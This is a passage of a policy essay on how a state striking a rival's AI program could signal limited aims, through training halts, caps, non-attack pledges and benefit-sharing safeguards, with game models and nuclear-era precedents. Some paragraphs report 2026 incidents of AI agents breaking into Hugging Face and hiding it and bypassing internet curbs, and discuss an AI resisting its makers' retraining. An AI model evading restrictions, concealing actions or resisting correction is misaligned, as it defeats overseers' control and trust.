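The hardest term to write is the penalty for a striker that attacks a target that has complied. The draft treaty requires an attacker to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and forbids using an attack as a pretext for regime change or wider military aims. But it also asks members not to retaliate against attacks that meet its terms, and leaves the council to decide which attacks do. The Iran deal let Iran stop complying if the other side reimposed sanctions. When Iran did stop, it ended up with more enriched uranium, a ruined economy and eventually a war. If the only penalty is that the limit lapses, it would do little to deter a striker that is already bombing its target's data centers.

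A penalty would have to deprive the striker of something it couldn't easily recover by force. Scher and colleagues mention off-switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's large clusters, though they offer these as a deterrent to leaving the treaty. A target could use such a switch without killing anyone, but the switch would need to work after the target's data centers had burned down, and few governments would let a rival hold one. Other countries could instead promise to sell the target the equipment it needs to rebuild. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a Dutch promise to supply them would be valuable to China. But Washington has already pressed the Netherlands to keep those machines out of China, and Beijing would have to believe that the Dutch would resist the same pressure during a war.

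## Whether the striker restrains its own AI development

A target that agrees to stop training large models will want to know whether the striker has stopped too. If the striker continues, the gap between them grows by a month for every month the target pauses. If the striker also stops, it gains nothing in the race from the strike, and the target can more easily believe that the striker wanted only delay.

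### What a halt costs each kind of striker

In the two-striker model, the target's estimate of the chance that its rival seeks dominance rose to 43% after a strike. Suppose 90% of dominance-seekers would keep training after the strike, compared with 40% of delay-seekers. The target's estimate then rises to 63% if it sees training continue and falls to 11% if it sees training stop.

The 40% allows for strikers that sincerely want only to slow AI progress but keep training their own AI. A government might fear a third country, want stronger AI for safety research, or lack the legal power to make its companies stop. Continued training is therefore evidence of a bid for dominance, but far from proof.

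A signal is useful only if sending it hurts a dominance-seeker much more than a delay-seeker, and halting its own AI development is one of the best such signals a striker can offer. A dominance-seeker that halts gives up the head start it attacked to get, whereas it could later recover any money it paid for the damage. Suppose a dominance-seeker values each month of head start at 12, while a delay-seeker loses 1.5 in business for each month it halts. In the earlier example, the target's trust was worth 60 to a dominance-seeker and 20 to a delay-seeker. To win that trust, the dominance-seeker would halt for up to five months and the delay-seeker for up to 13. The target can therefore tell them apart only if the halt lasts more than five months.

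A halt to the striker's own AI development is weaker evidence of its intentions when it has a big lead. A state that is two years ahead can stop for a year and still be a year ahead, so even a state seeking dominance might accept the pause.

### Four forms of restraint

Suppose the striker leads by seven months, which is the average US lead over China according to Epoch AI, and the strike delays the target by six months. If the striker doesn't restrain itself, its lead grows to 13 months. To limit that gain, it could stop its own AI development for as long as the target is stopped, or have stopped six months before it attacked. It could also train nothing better than the target's best model until the target catches up, or keep training and promise not to exploit the delay.

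| Form | Months of progress given up | Lead afterwards | What the target can observe | How fast the striker can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching halt | 6 | 7 months | Roughly, whether large training sites are idle | Within days |
| Halt begun before the strike | 12 | 1 month | The same, with a six-month record by the day of the strike | Within days, but the lost months are gone |
| Cap at the target's level | 13 | None | Released models, but not secret ones | As soon as it can train a better model |
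| Pledge not to exploit the delay | 0 | 13 months | Nothing until the striker breaks it | At once |

A matching halt to the striker's own AI development is easy to explain, but it starts too late to reassure the target. On the day of the bombing, the striker has not yet given up anything, and the target may have only days to decide whether to retaliate. A striker seeking dominance could announce a halt, wait until the danger of retaliation had passed, and resume training after two months.

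A halt begun six months before the strike avoids this problem. By the day of the attack, a dominance-seeker would already have lost 72 by halting, more than it would gain from the target's trust. The halt also cuts the striker's lead to one month, leaving less to exploit if its leaders later change their minds. But few governments would let a rival close most of the gap while they waited. A government that did might also find the rival willing to talk, which could make the strike unnecessary.

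The cap restricts a leader much more than a state that is behind. A striker that trailed by four months could train for the first four months of the target's six-month delay, catch up, and pause for only the remaining two months. The cap also does not specify what a leader may do with the better models it already has. If the leader keeps running them, they can continue to help with its research while the target catches up.

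The pledge is the weakest of the four because a striker seeking dominance would make it just as readily. A striker could strengthen the pledge by naming actions that the target can see, such as new export controls or a takeover of the target's foreign customers, but it would still give up no AI progress.

### Why equal limits may be unequal

If both sides freeze their AI programs, the leader keeps its lead for as long as the freeze lasts. A striker that proposes a freeze just after widening the gap is asking the target to accept the gap at its widest.

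A common cap on training does not account for how many chips each side has, although it looks fairer. Suppose two states may each train models with up to 10^25 operations. One has five times as many chips as the other, and each needs 100,000 chips to serve its customers.

| | Richer state | Poorer state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest legal training run | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 to 1 |
| AI chips | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 5 to 1 |
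| Time for one such run, using every chip | 2.8 hours | 14 hours | 1 to 5 |
| Chips left after serving customers | 900,000 | 100,000 | 9 to 1 |

The cap hardly restricts either state's use of its chips, since each could finish the largest legal run in under a day. If each remaining chip can run one AI researcher, the richer state has 900,000 researchers and the poorer state has 100,000. Each extra researcher usually adds less than the one before, but if output rises with the square root of their number, the richer state still does three times as much research. Some of that research will make training more efficient, so the richer state's models will improve faster under the same cap.

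The timing of the strike also matters. If the richer state had first destroyed half of the poorer state's chips, the remaining 100,000 would all be serving customers, leaving none for research.

The real gap may be wider than five to one. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its export restrictions. It also cites an analysis in which China's Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic is arguing for tighter controls, so it has a reason to choose striking figures, but a Chinese negotiator who read them would be unlikely to accept a cap that covered only training.

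The two states could instead each limit AI research to 100,000 chips. The richer state would then have to leave 800,000 chips idle or use them for ordinary work, and prove that none of them was doing research.

States have sometimes accepted unequal limits in return for other concessions. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to three tons of battleships for every five that the United States had, and the Americans promised not to fortify their bases in the western Pacific. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

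### Restraint as the start of a deal

Delaney expects that the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American AI development while racing ahead with its own. But he thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own program if the Americans slowed down, which would make a negotiated slowdown easier. He adds that Washington could avoid appearing to give in by saying it slowed down because of its own safety worries.

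The escalation part of this argument is convincing, but the rest depends on what China fears. If it fears superintelligence itself, it has good reason to limit its own program, but if it fears only American dominance, it might prefer to attack, catch up and keep developing AI.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, work out when two countries would both go slowly. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. At equal speeds, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower one's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the expected harm from a more dangerous AGI. When its rival is going slowly, a country gains by accelerating if

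(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, the left side is 16. The table gives one country's expected payoff for two values of c.

| What the two countries do | If c is 10 | If c is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does, so both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they could have had by both slowing down. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. When c is 30, neither gains by leaving a joint slowdown. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating too, because the slower country suffers the full harm anyway and is less likely to win. A striker's halt is therefore useful only if the target believes it is real.

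In a longer version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. The chance that it doesn't arrive in a given round is p. Until it does, each country earns C per round if both go slowly, and a country that accelerates alone earns F. If each sticks to one pace throughout, a joint slowdown holds when

((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

When c is 10, the bracketed term is 6. Going slowly then has to yield only 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, but 6 more if the chance is 50%. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer. Even 0.67 may be too much to expect, since a country that races alone would normally gain more in the meantime than one that goes slowly.

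Cooperation is easier if the countries can respond to each other. Suppose both go slowly until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If AGI is unlikely enough to arrive in any one round, the slowdown holds as long as both earn more by going slowly than they would if both raced. This seems much more plausible, but the threat of racing in response works only if each country can detect the other's racing, as Abraham and colleagues stress. They also recall the standard result that in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, both sides defect from the start because neither has any reason to cooperate at the end, which is a problem for temporary halts.

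The RAND model doesn't include attacks, but it can be used to estimate the value of a striker's restraint. Suppose a strike cuts the target's chance of being first to 10%. If the striker then accelerates, the target's expected payoff is 18 when c is 10. If the striker instead halts until the target has recovered, the chances stay even and the target's expected payoff is 60, less the damage from the strike. The halt is therefore worth 42 to the target. The model assumes that both countries have the same information and assess the risks the same way, so it can't be used to judge whether the halt is sincere.

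### Promising not to attack

Mazarr proposes a different kind of restraint, in which the United States and China would formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. Washington could make this official doctrine. It would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that other countries would not think it meant to subjugate them. Mazarr acknowledges that the two sides trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem, and treats the promises as a foundation for further measures, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

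A promise not to attack would be easier to verify than a halt. A state can hide a training run, but it can't easily hide the bombing of a data center, so each side would usually know if the other had broken the promise. Cyberattacks would be harder to trace. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, despite fighting a war in 1999. These exchanges are an encouraging precedent for a register of AI sites.

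Mazarr's proposal would not slow AI down, though, because he wants the United States to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind. If leads compound, the country that is behind will be tempted to break its promise while it still can. Once a state has attacked, it can offer only a promise not to attack again, which the target has good reason to doubt.

### The company pauses of 2026

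Chinese leaders would judge an American halt partly by what Americans had done before it. In 2026, American companies paused some of their AI training for safety reasons. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

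In September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training that involved tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

These pauses cost money, so they are good evidence that the companies were worried about their own systems, but they are very little evidence about American strategy. OpenAI could not stop its competitors from training, and it could restart whenever it was satisfied with its safeguards. It also had no say over whether the United States would attack. The pauses would have been about as likely whether Washington wanted dominance or only delay, so they should barely change Beijing's suspicions.

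A state commitment would have to cover every large developer in the country and stay in force even if one of them changed its mind. Delaney notes that independent private companies make many of the key decisions about American AI, though he expects the government to take a more active role if China attacks. Until the government takes that role, a president who promised to halt American training would first need the power to make the companies comply.

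### Slowing down while staying ahead

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* lists his proposals: independent safety evaluators inside companies, coordination among the leading developers, and more international cooperation. Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, backed the general idea.

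Amodei wrote that pacing AI development globally would "require cooperation with China", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). But he warned that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous and wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. In May, Anthropic had defended its goal of a 12-to-24-month lead partly by arguing that a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety checks.

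The two positions are consistent, because a country that is barely ahead may not risk slowing down until its lead is comfortable. But China would be slowing down while already behind, with fewer chips, and the restrictions would keep it behind. The Los Angeles Times quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asking what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to compute.

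In response, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and a Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China's Commerce Ministry, responding to separate American accusations about copying AI models, said the United States wanted to monopolize the AI industry. A strike meant to slow AI progress would raise the same suspicion and give far more grounds for it.

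President Trump gave Beijing more direct evidence the day after Amodei's essay appeared, when he played down calls for his administration to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Later that month he said the country was not going to put on the brakes, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*. If his government attacked a Chinese data center and then announced an American halt, these remarks would give Chinese officials reason to doubt the halt.

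Chinese leaders have not offered to slow down either. Xi Jinping's statements call for coordination and human control, and the Foreign Ministry wants AI development to be "open and inclusive". The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for China to speed up work on its system for preventing AI security risks. China could do all of this while training larger models as fast as its chips allow. An American reader would find little evidence in these statements that a Chinese strike was meant only to buy time.

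### The US-China AI dialogue

The US and Chinese governments are at least talking. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan, in talks that left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). By 26 September, both governments had announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical except that only the US text calls AI "Super Intelligence".

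In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Technology policy specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

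If an American company's agents escaped and damaged a Chinese data center, Beijing might mistake the accident for a delaying strike. The United States could use the incident channel to explain quickly what had happened. But a government that had attacked deliberately could also claim it was an accident, so China would want to see logs and other evidence before it relaxed.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) quotes Xi's more general wish that AI should always remain under human control. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026,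 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The agreement doesn't limit AI training. It also wouldn't stop a delaying strike, because a president could personally order the bombing of a data center and still comply with it. The summit didn't soften the competition either. Three days before it, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump announced "joint guardrails" after the summit but repeated that whoever wins will win, while Bessent said of the race that "we must stay ahead".

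The two presidents are next due to meet in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A promise not to attack each other's AI facilities would be easier to agree on there than a halt, because neither country would have to slow down. It would also rule out a strike meant to delay the other country's progress, so a government that still wanted that option would have to refuse or sign in bad faith.

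## Promises to share the benefits of AI

If the striker only promised not to attack, the target would keep its data centers and have no reason to stop training better models in them. The striker could give it a reason by offering a share of what its own advanced AI produces. The target would accept the delay in return for money, technology or influence.

Hendrycks and colleagues end *Superintelligence Strategy* by imagining a period of economic growth and détente in which several states supervise the slow development of superintelligence, with a low tolerance for risk and "negotiated benefit-sharing". Their conclusion doesn't specify who would receive what, or what would happen if the leading state later refused to share the benefits.

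### Money, access, compute and control

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things a country could share: the resources for developing AI (such as compute, data and trained staff), access to finished AI systems, and the money that AI earns. It adds that "sharing governance", a say in international decisions about AI, could be another way to share benefits. The table adapts this list to a striker and its target.

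| What the striker shares | Example | What the target gains | How the striker could take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | A percentage of AI companies' profits | Money for any purpose | Stop paying |
| Access | Use of the striker's best models over the internet | Better research and public services | Switch off the service |
| Compute | Chips, or time on the striker's chips | The means to run models, and perhaps to train them | Easily if the chips are in the striker's country, otherwise with difficulty |
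| Control | A veto over large training runs or military uses | The power to block what it fears | Ignore the veto, unless the target holds something that enforces it |

Most research on benefit-sharing is about poorer countries, not rivals. For example, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) worry in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that AI development could exclude billions of people, especially outside the rich world. Dennis and colleagues briefly consider rivals. They suggest that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position in AI, it might offer its competitors restricted and conditional benefits to reassure them that it would preserve their basic economic and security interests. They expect this to be politically harder and riskier than sharing with other countries. It would also be a big change, since in January 2025 the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all excluded China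 from their services.

Money is the most flexible benefit, but a target that fears domination may value control more. Suppose, as in the earlier model of retaliation, the target sees a 43% chance that the striker seeks dominance, which would mean a loss of 100 for the target. A veto that cut this chance to 20% would be worth 23. If the striker offered money instead, it would have to promise about 40 to match the veto, because a striker that achieved dominance would presumably stop paying, so the target would expect to receive the money only 57% of the time.

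Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that a government that shares wealth with citizens who lose their jobs to AI can later withhold it. They therefore suggest also giving each person a key to a portion of the country's compute, which only that person could use or lease out. A state with keys to some of its rival's chips would have the same kind of leverage, because it could refuse to let them be used, much as workers can refuse to work.

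Some proposals would have countries share control of AI by developing it jointly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes a treaty-based project through which countries otherwise left out of the race could influence the direction of AI development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a project run by the United States and its allies, which would do much less to reassure China. The paper treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive for other countries to cooperate, and countries without certified AI regulation could not import them.

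### A promise with nine months of enforcement

Whatever the striker offers, it has to keep its promise after it has become stronger. Suppose that breaking the promise would gain the striker 30, made up of 20 in payments it no longer makes and 10 from using its AI to dominate the target. The target can respond with trade restrictions, cyberattacks and other measures that would cost the striker 50 today. As the striker pulls ahead, that cost halves every year. After t years it is 50 / 2^t, which falls to 30 when

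t = log₂(50 / 30) ≈ 0.74 years

Even a cynical striker keeps its promise for about nine months, but after that the target has to rely on the striker's goodwill. If the first yearly payment is due after 12 months, a target that assumes the worst will not count on receiving any of the payments.

The striker can extend this period by handing over part of the 20 in advance or by giving the target a key to some of its chips.

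| Arrangement | Gain from breaking the promise | Cost of breaking it after t years | How long the promise holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise alone | 30 | 50 / 2^t | 9 months |
| 10 paid in advance | 20 | 50 / 2^t | 16 months |
| 20 paid in advance | 10 | 50 / 2^t | 28 months |
| Key to chips worth 20 to the striker | 30 | 50 / 2^t + 20 | 28 months |
| Key to chips worth 30 to the striker | 30 | 50 / 2^t + 30 | Indefinitely |

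With payment in advance, the striker still gains 10 from dominating the target, so the promise can't last forever. The key can make it last because the key keeps its value as the target falls behind.

But the gain from domination may also grow as the striker gets stronger. If the gain from breaking the promise doubled every year, the promise alone would hold for only about four months, and even the key worth 30 would work for only 11 months. A key to a fixed share of the striker's chips would serve the target better than a key to a fixed number of them, because the share's value would grow with the striker's AI industry.

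Making the promise early doesn't solve the problem. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donating any profits that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could bring. A court could enforce such a contract against a company, but not against a state with a decisive strategic advantage. The record of voluntary promises isn't encouraging either. Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. They also cite reports that OpenAI, which originally capped its investors' returns and directed the excess to a nonprofit, planned to abandon that model to attract more investment.

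### Who could revoke each safeguard?

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies share AI's benefits with countries that regulate dangerous AI and help stop it from spreading. He warns that a country might leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received, so the benefits have to strengthen recipients without becoming dangerous if one defects. Under his proposal, countries that broke the rules could lose access to the most advanced AI hardware and software.

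This protects the provider but leaves the recipient dependent on it. Dennis and colleagues note that a country that plans around promised benefits and then loses them could end up more vulnerable than before. A safeguard for the target should therefore be hard for the striker to revoke, but the striker won't agree to one that gives the target the capability the strike was meant to delay.

Payment in advance does well on the first count, provided the target controls the money. Other governments can freeze deposits in foreign banks, as Western governments did with about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, so the target would want gold, goods or assets at home. However, the target could spend the money on chips and researchers, in which case the striker would be funding the program it had just bombed. Payment in food or medicine would help only a little, because the target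 could spend what it saved on AI. Once the striker has paid everything, it has nothing left to withhold if the target starts training again.

The striker could instead put compute in the target's country. Iran's experience with a French uranium enrichment plant shows why a target might insist on this. In the 1970s Iran lent France $1 billion and took an indirect 10% stake in the plant. It cancelled its contract after the 1979 revolution, and when it later asked for its share of the uranium, France refused. Chips inside the target's borders would be harder to take back, though the striker could still bomb them or withhold spare parts. But such chips are very close to what the strike was meant to deny the target. At the speed assumed earlier, 20,000 H100 chips could perform 10^25 operations in about six days. If the striker kept control of the chips through locks, it could use the locks to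 cut off the target's access.

The two states could divide a model's encrypted weights so that neither could run the model without the other's part, which would give the target a veto over its use. But weights are easy to copy, and the target couldn't be sure that the striker, which trained the model, hadn't kept a complete version. The striker could also train a better model and let the shared one become obsolete. Giving the target a complete copy would prevent the striker from revoking access, but the target would then have the striker's best AI immediately. Joint keys to chips look better than joint weights, because a data center is much harder to duplicate secretly than a file.

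A third country could guarantee the deal by threatening to punish the striker for breaking it, without giving the target any AI capability. The striker would probably press the guarantor to withdraw, and the guarantor's leverage might decline along with the target's. If other countries added 30 to the initial punishment of 50, and the total still halved every year, the promise would hold for 17 months instead of nine. Guarantors would help more if they held a deposit that the striker would lose by breaking the deal. A deposit of 30 would have the same effect as the key worth 30, as long as the striker never became strong enough to take the deposit back by force.

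Delaney suggests building a rule into American AI systems against helping to overthrow foreign governments. The rule would also make them block attempts to create a new AI without it. It would give the target no new capability, but the striker could remove it by retraining the model, unless the AI successfully resisted. To prevent retraining, a striker that attacked because it feared uncontrollable AI would have to build an AI that refused to let its makers change it. The target would also need deep access to the model to check for hidden exceptions. And the rule would still let the striker take over the target's export markets or sabotage its next data center.

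None of these safeguards is enough alone. The most promising combination is probably a large early payment in goods, a deposit abroad, and joint keys to a share of the striker's chips. The keys matter most but are the furthest from existing, because they require tamper-resistant chips that neither side could secretly bypass.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. On 14 June its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority take control of all dangerous nuclear activities and promote peaceful ones. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed instead to ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones before setting up controls. The two sides never agreed, and the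 Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

On a generous reading of the Baruch Plan, the United States offered to give up an enormous advantage, and Stalin refused because he wanted a bomb and didn't want inspectors. He had ordered a crash program in August 1945, so he may well have refused any terms. But the plan asked the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own work while the Americans kept their bombs for an unspecified time. Even if the Americans had then destroyed every bomb, they would still have known how to build more. They also kept testing, and exploded a bomb at Bikini Atoll less than three weeks after Baruch's speech.

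Both readings can be true. Even a government much less hostile than Stalin's would have had good reason to object to the order of events. The order is also the main weakness of a striker's offer, because the target would have to stop at once, while the striker could delay sharing the benefits until it was strong enough to refuse.

### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The nuclear powers would contribute nuclear material to an international agency, which would help other countries use it for medicine, farming and electricity. O'Keefe uses this proposal as a model for sharing AI. The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning nuclear weapons, but it became a founding member of the agency, the IAEA, in 1957. Eisenhower hadn't asked it to give up its own bombs, so its decision to join is weak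 evidence that a rival would stop developing AI in return for benefits.

If a striker promised to share the benefits of AI with its target, the target might misuse what it received, and the striker might later go back on its promise. Nuclear cooperation with India ran into both problems. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that used American heavy water. The United States had agreed in 1963 to fuel India's Tarapur power station for 30 years, but in 1978 Congress passed a law that required countries receiving such fuel to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. India refused, and France took over the supply in the early 1980s.

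Americans could reasonably complain that India had abused their help, and India that Washington had changed the terms of a signed agreement. O'Keefe adds that some people in poorer countries feel the IAEA's sharing programs have fallen short of their aims, so he thinks a similar program for AI would need to be more ambitious.

### Libya

In December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programs. In return, Washington lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. But in March 2011, the United States, Britain, France and other countries began bombing his forces during a revolt, under a UN mandate to protect civilians. Rebels killed him that October.

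Within days of the first bombs falling on Libya in 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry said the 2003 agreement had been a trick to disarm the country before attacking it. That claim is probably wrong about American and British intentions in 2003. Nobody foresaw the revolt, the United States and Britain both had different leaders by 2011, and neither had publicly promised to protect Gaddafi from his own people. It's also unclear whether keeping the nuclear program would have saved him, since Libya was still years from a bomb when he gave it up.

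But this defense of the West would only slightly comfort a target. It implies that leaders can make a sincere offer and deliver most of what they promised, and that their successors can still help overthrow the recipient when the chance arises. By then Gaddafi had very little he could use to punish them. China would still have its nuclear weapons, but it could hardly use them to make another country hand over an overdue share of AI's benefits.

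### An offer beside a threat

A striker that offers to share benefits while preparing to bomb is telling the target to accept a deal or lose its data centers. The striker may mean the offer as reassurance, but the target could easily read it as a demand to submit. Dennis and colleagues describe a related danger, in which a leading state introduces new trade controls and then offers to ease them in return for an agreement that preserves its lead. A striker that destroyed a data center and then offered the target access to one of the striker's own would be doing much the same.

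The terms of the offer could make it less humiliating. O'Keefe wants the countries that would receive benefits to be "in the driver's seat" when deciding which benefits they would find attractive. A target might prefer a veto to cash, or chips to a subscription, partly because the two sides may disagree about what a delay is worth. The striker can learn what the target prefers only by asking, and it is more likely to get a useful answer before an attack.

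An offer made before a strike may also be better evidence of the striker's motive than one made afterward. Suppose half of delay-seekers would make a serious offer before any strike, with part of it delivered in advance, but only a fifth of dominance-seekers would. After such an offer, the target would put the chance that the striker seeks dominance at 9%, down from 20%. If the talks then failed and the striker attacked, that estimate would rise to 23%, which is below the 30% at which the target retaliates. After a strike, both kinds of striker would be eager to avoid retaliation and might make the same offer equally often, in which case the offer would leave the estimate at 43%.

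This advantage disappears if the early offer comes with a deadline and visible preparations for war, because a state seeking dominance would be willing to issue an ultimatum too. An early offer might also lead the target to speed up its AI program to get better terms for stopping it. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing AI technology makes a race more intense, because a state that was too far behind to compete starts to think it could win. Offering money or a veto over the striker's training runs would have less of this effect than offering chips or model weights.

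The striker could also share something useful without demanding anything in return. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States gives China data on objects it tracks in space, because a satellite collision could harm both countries. Sharing a method for keeping AI agents under control might benefit both sides in the same way, provided the method didn't also make the agents much more capable. The method would be worth far less to the target than a year of AI progress, but the striker would have little reason to stop sharing it as the striker grew stronger, since both would suffer if the target lost control of its AI.
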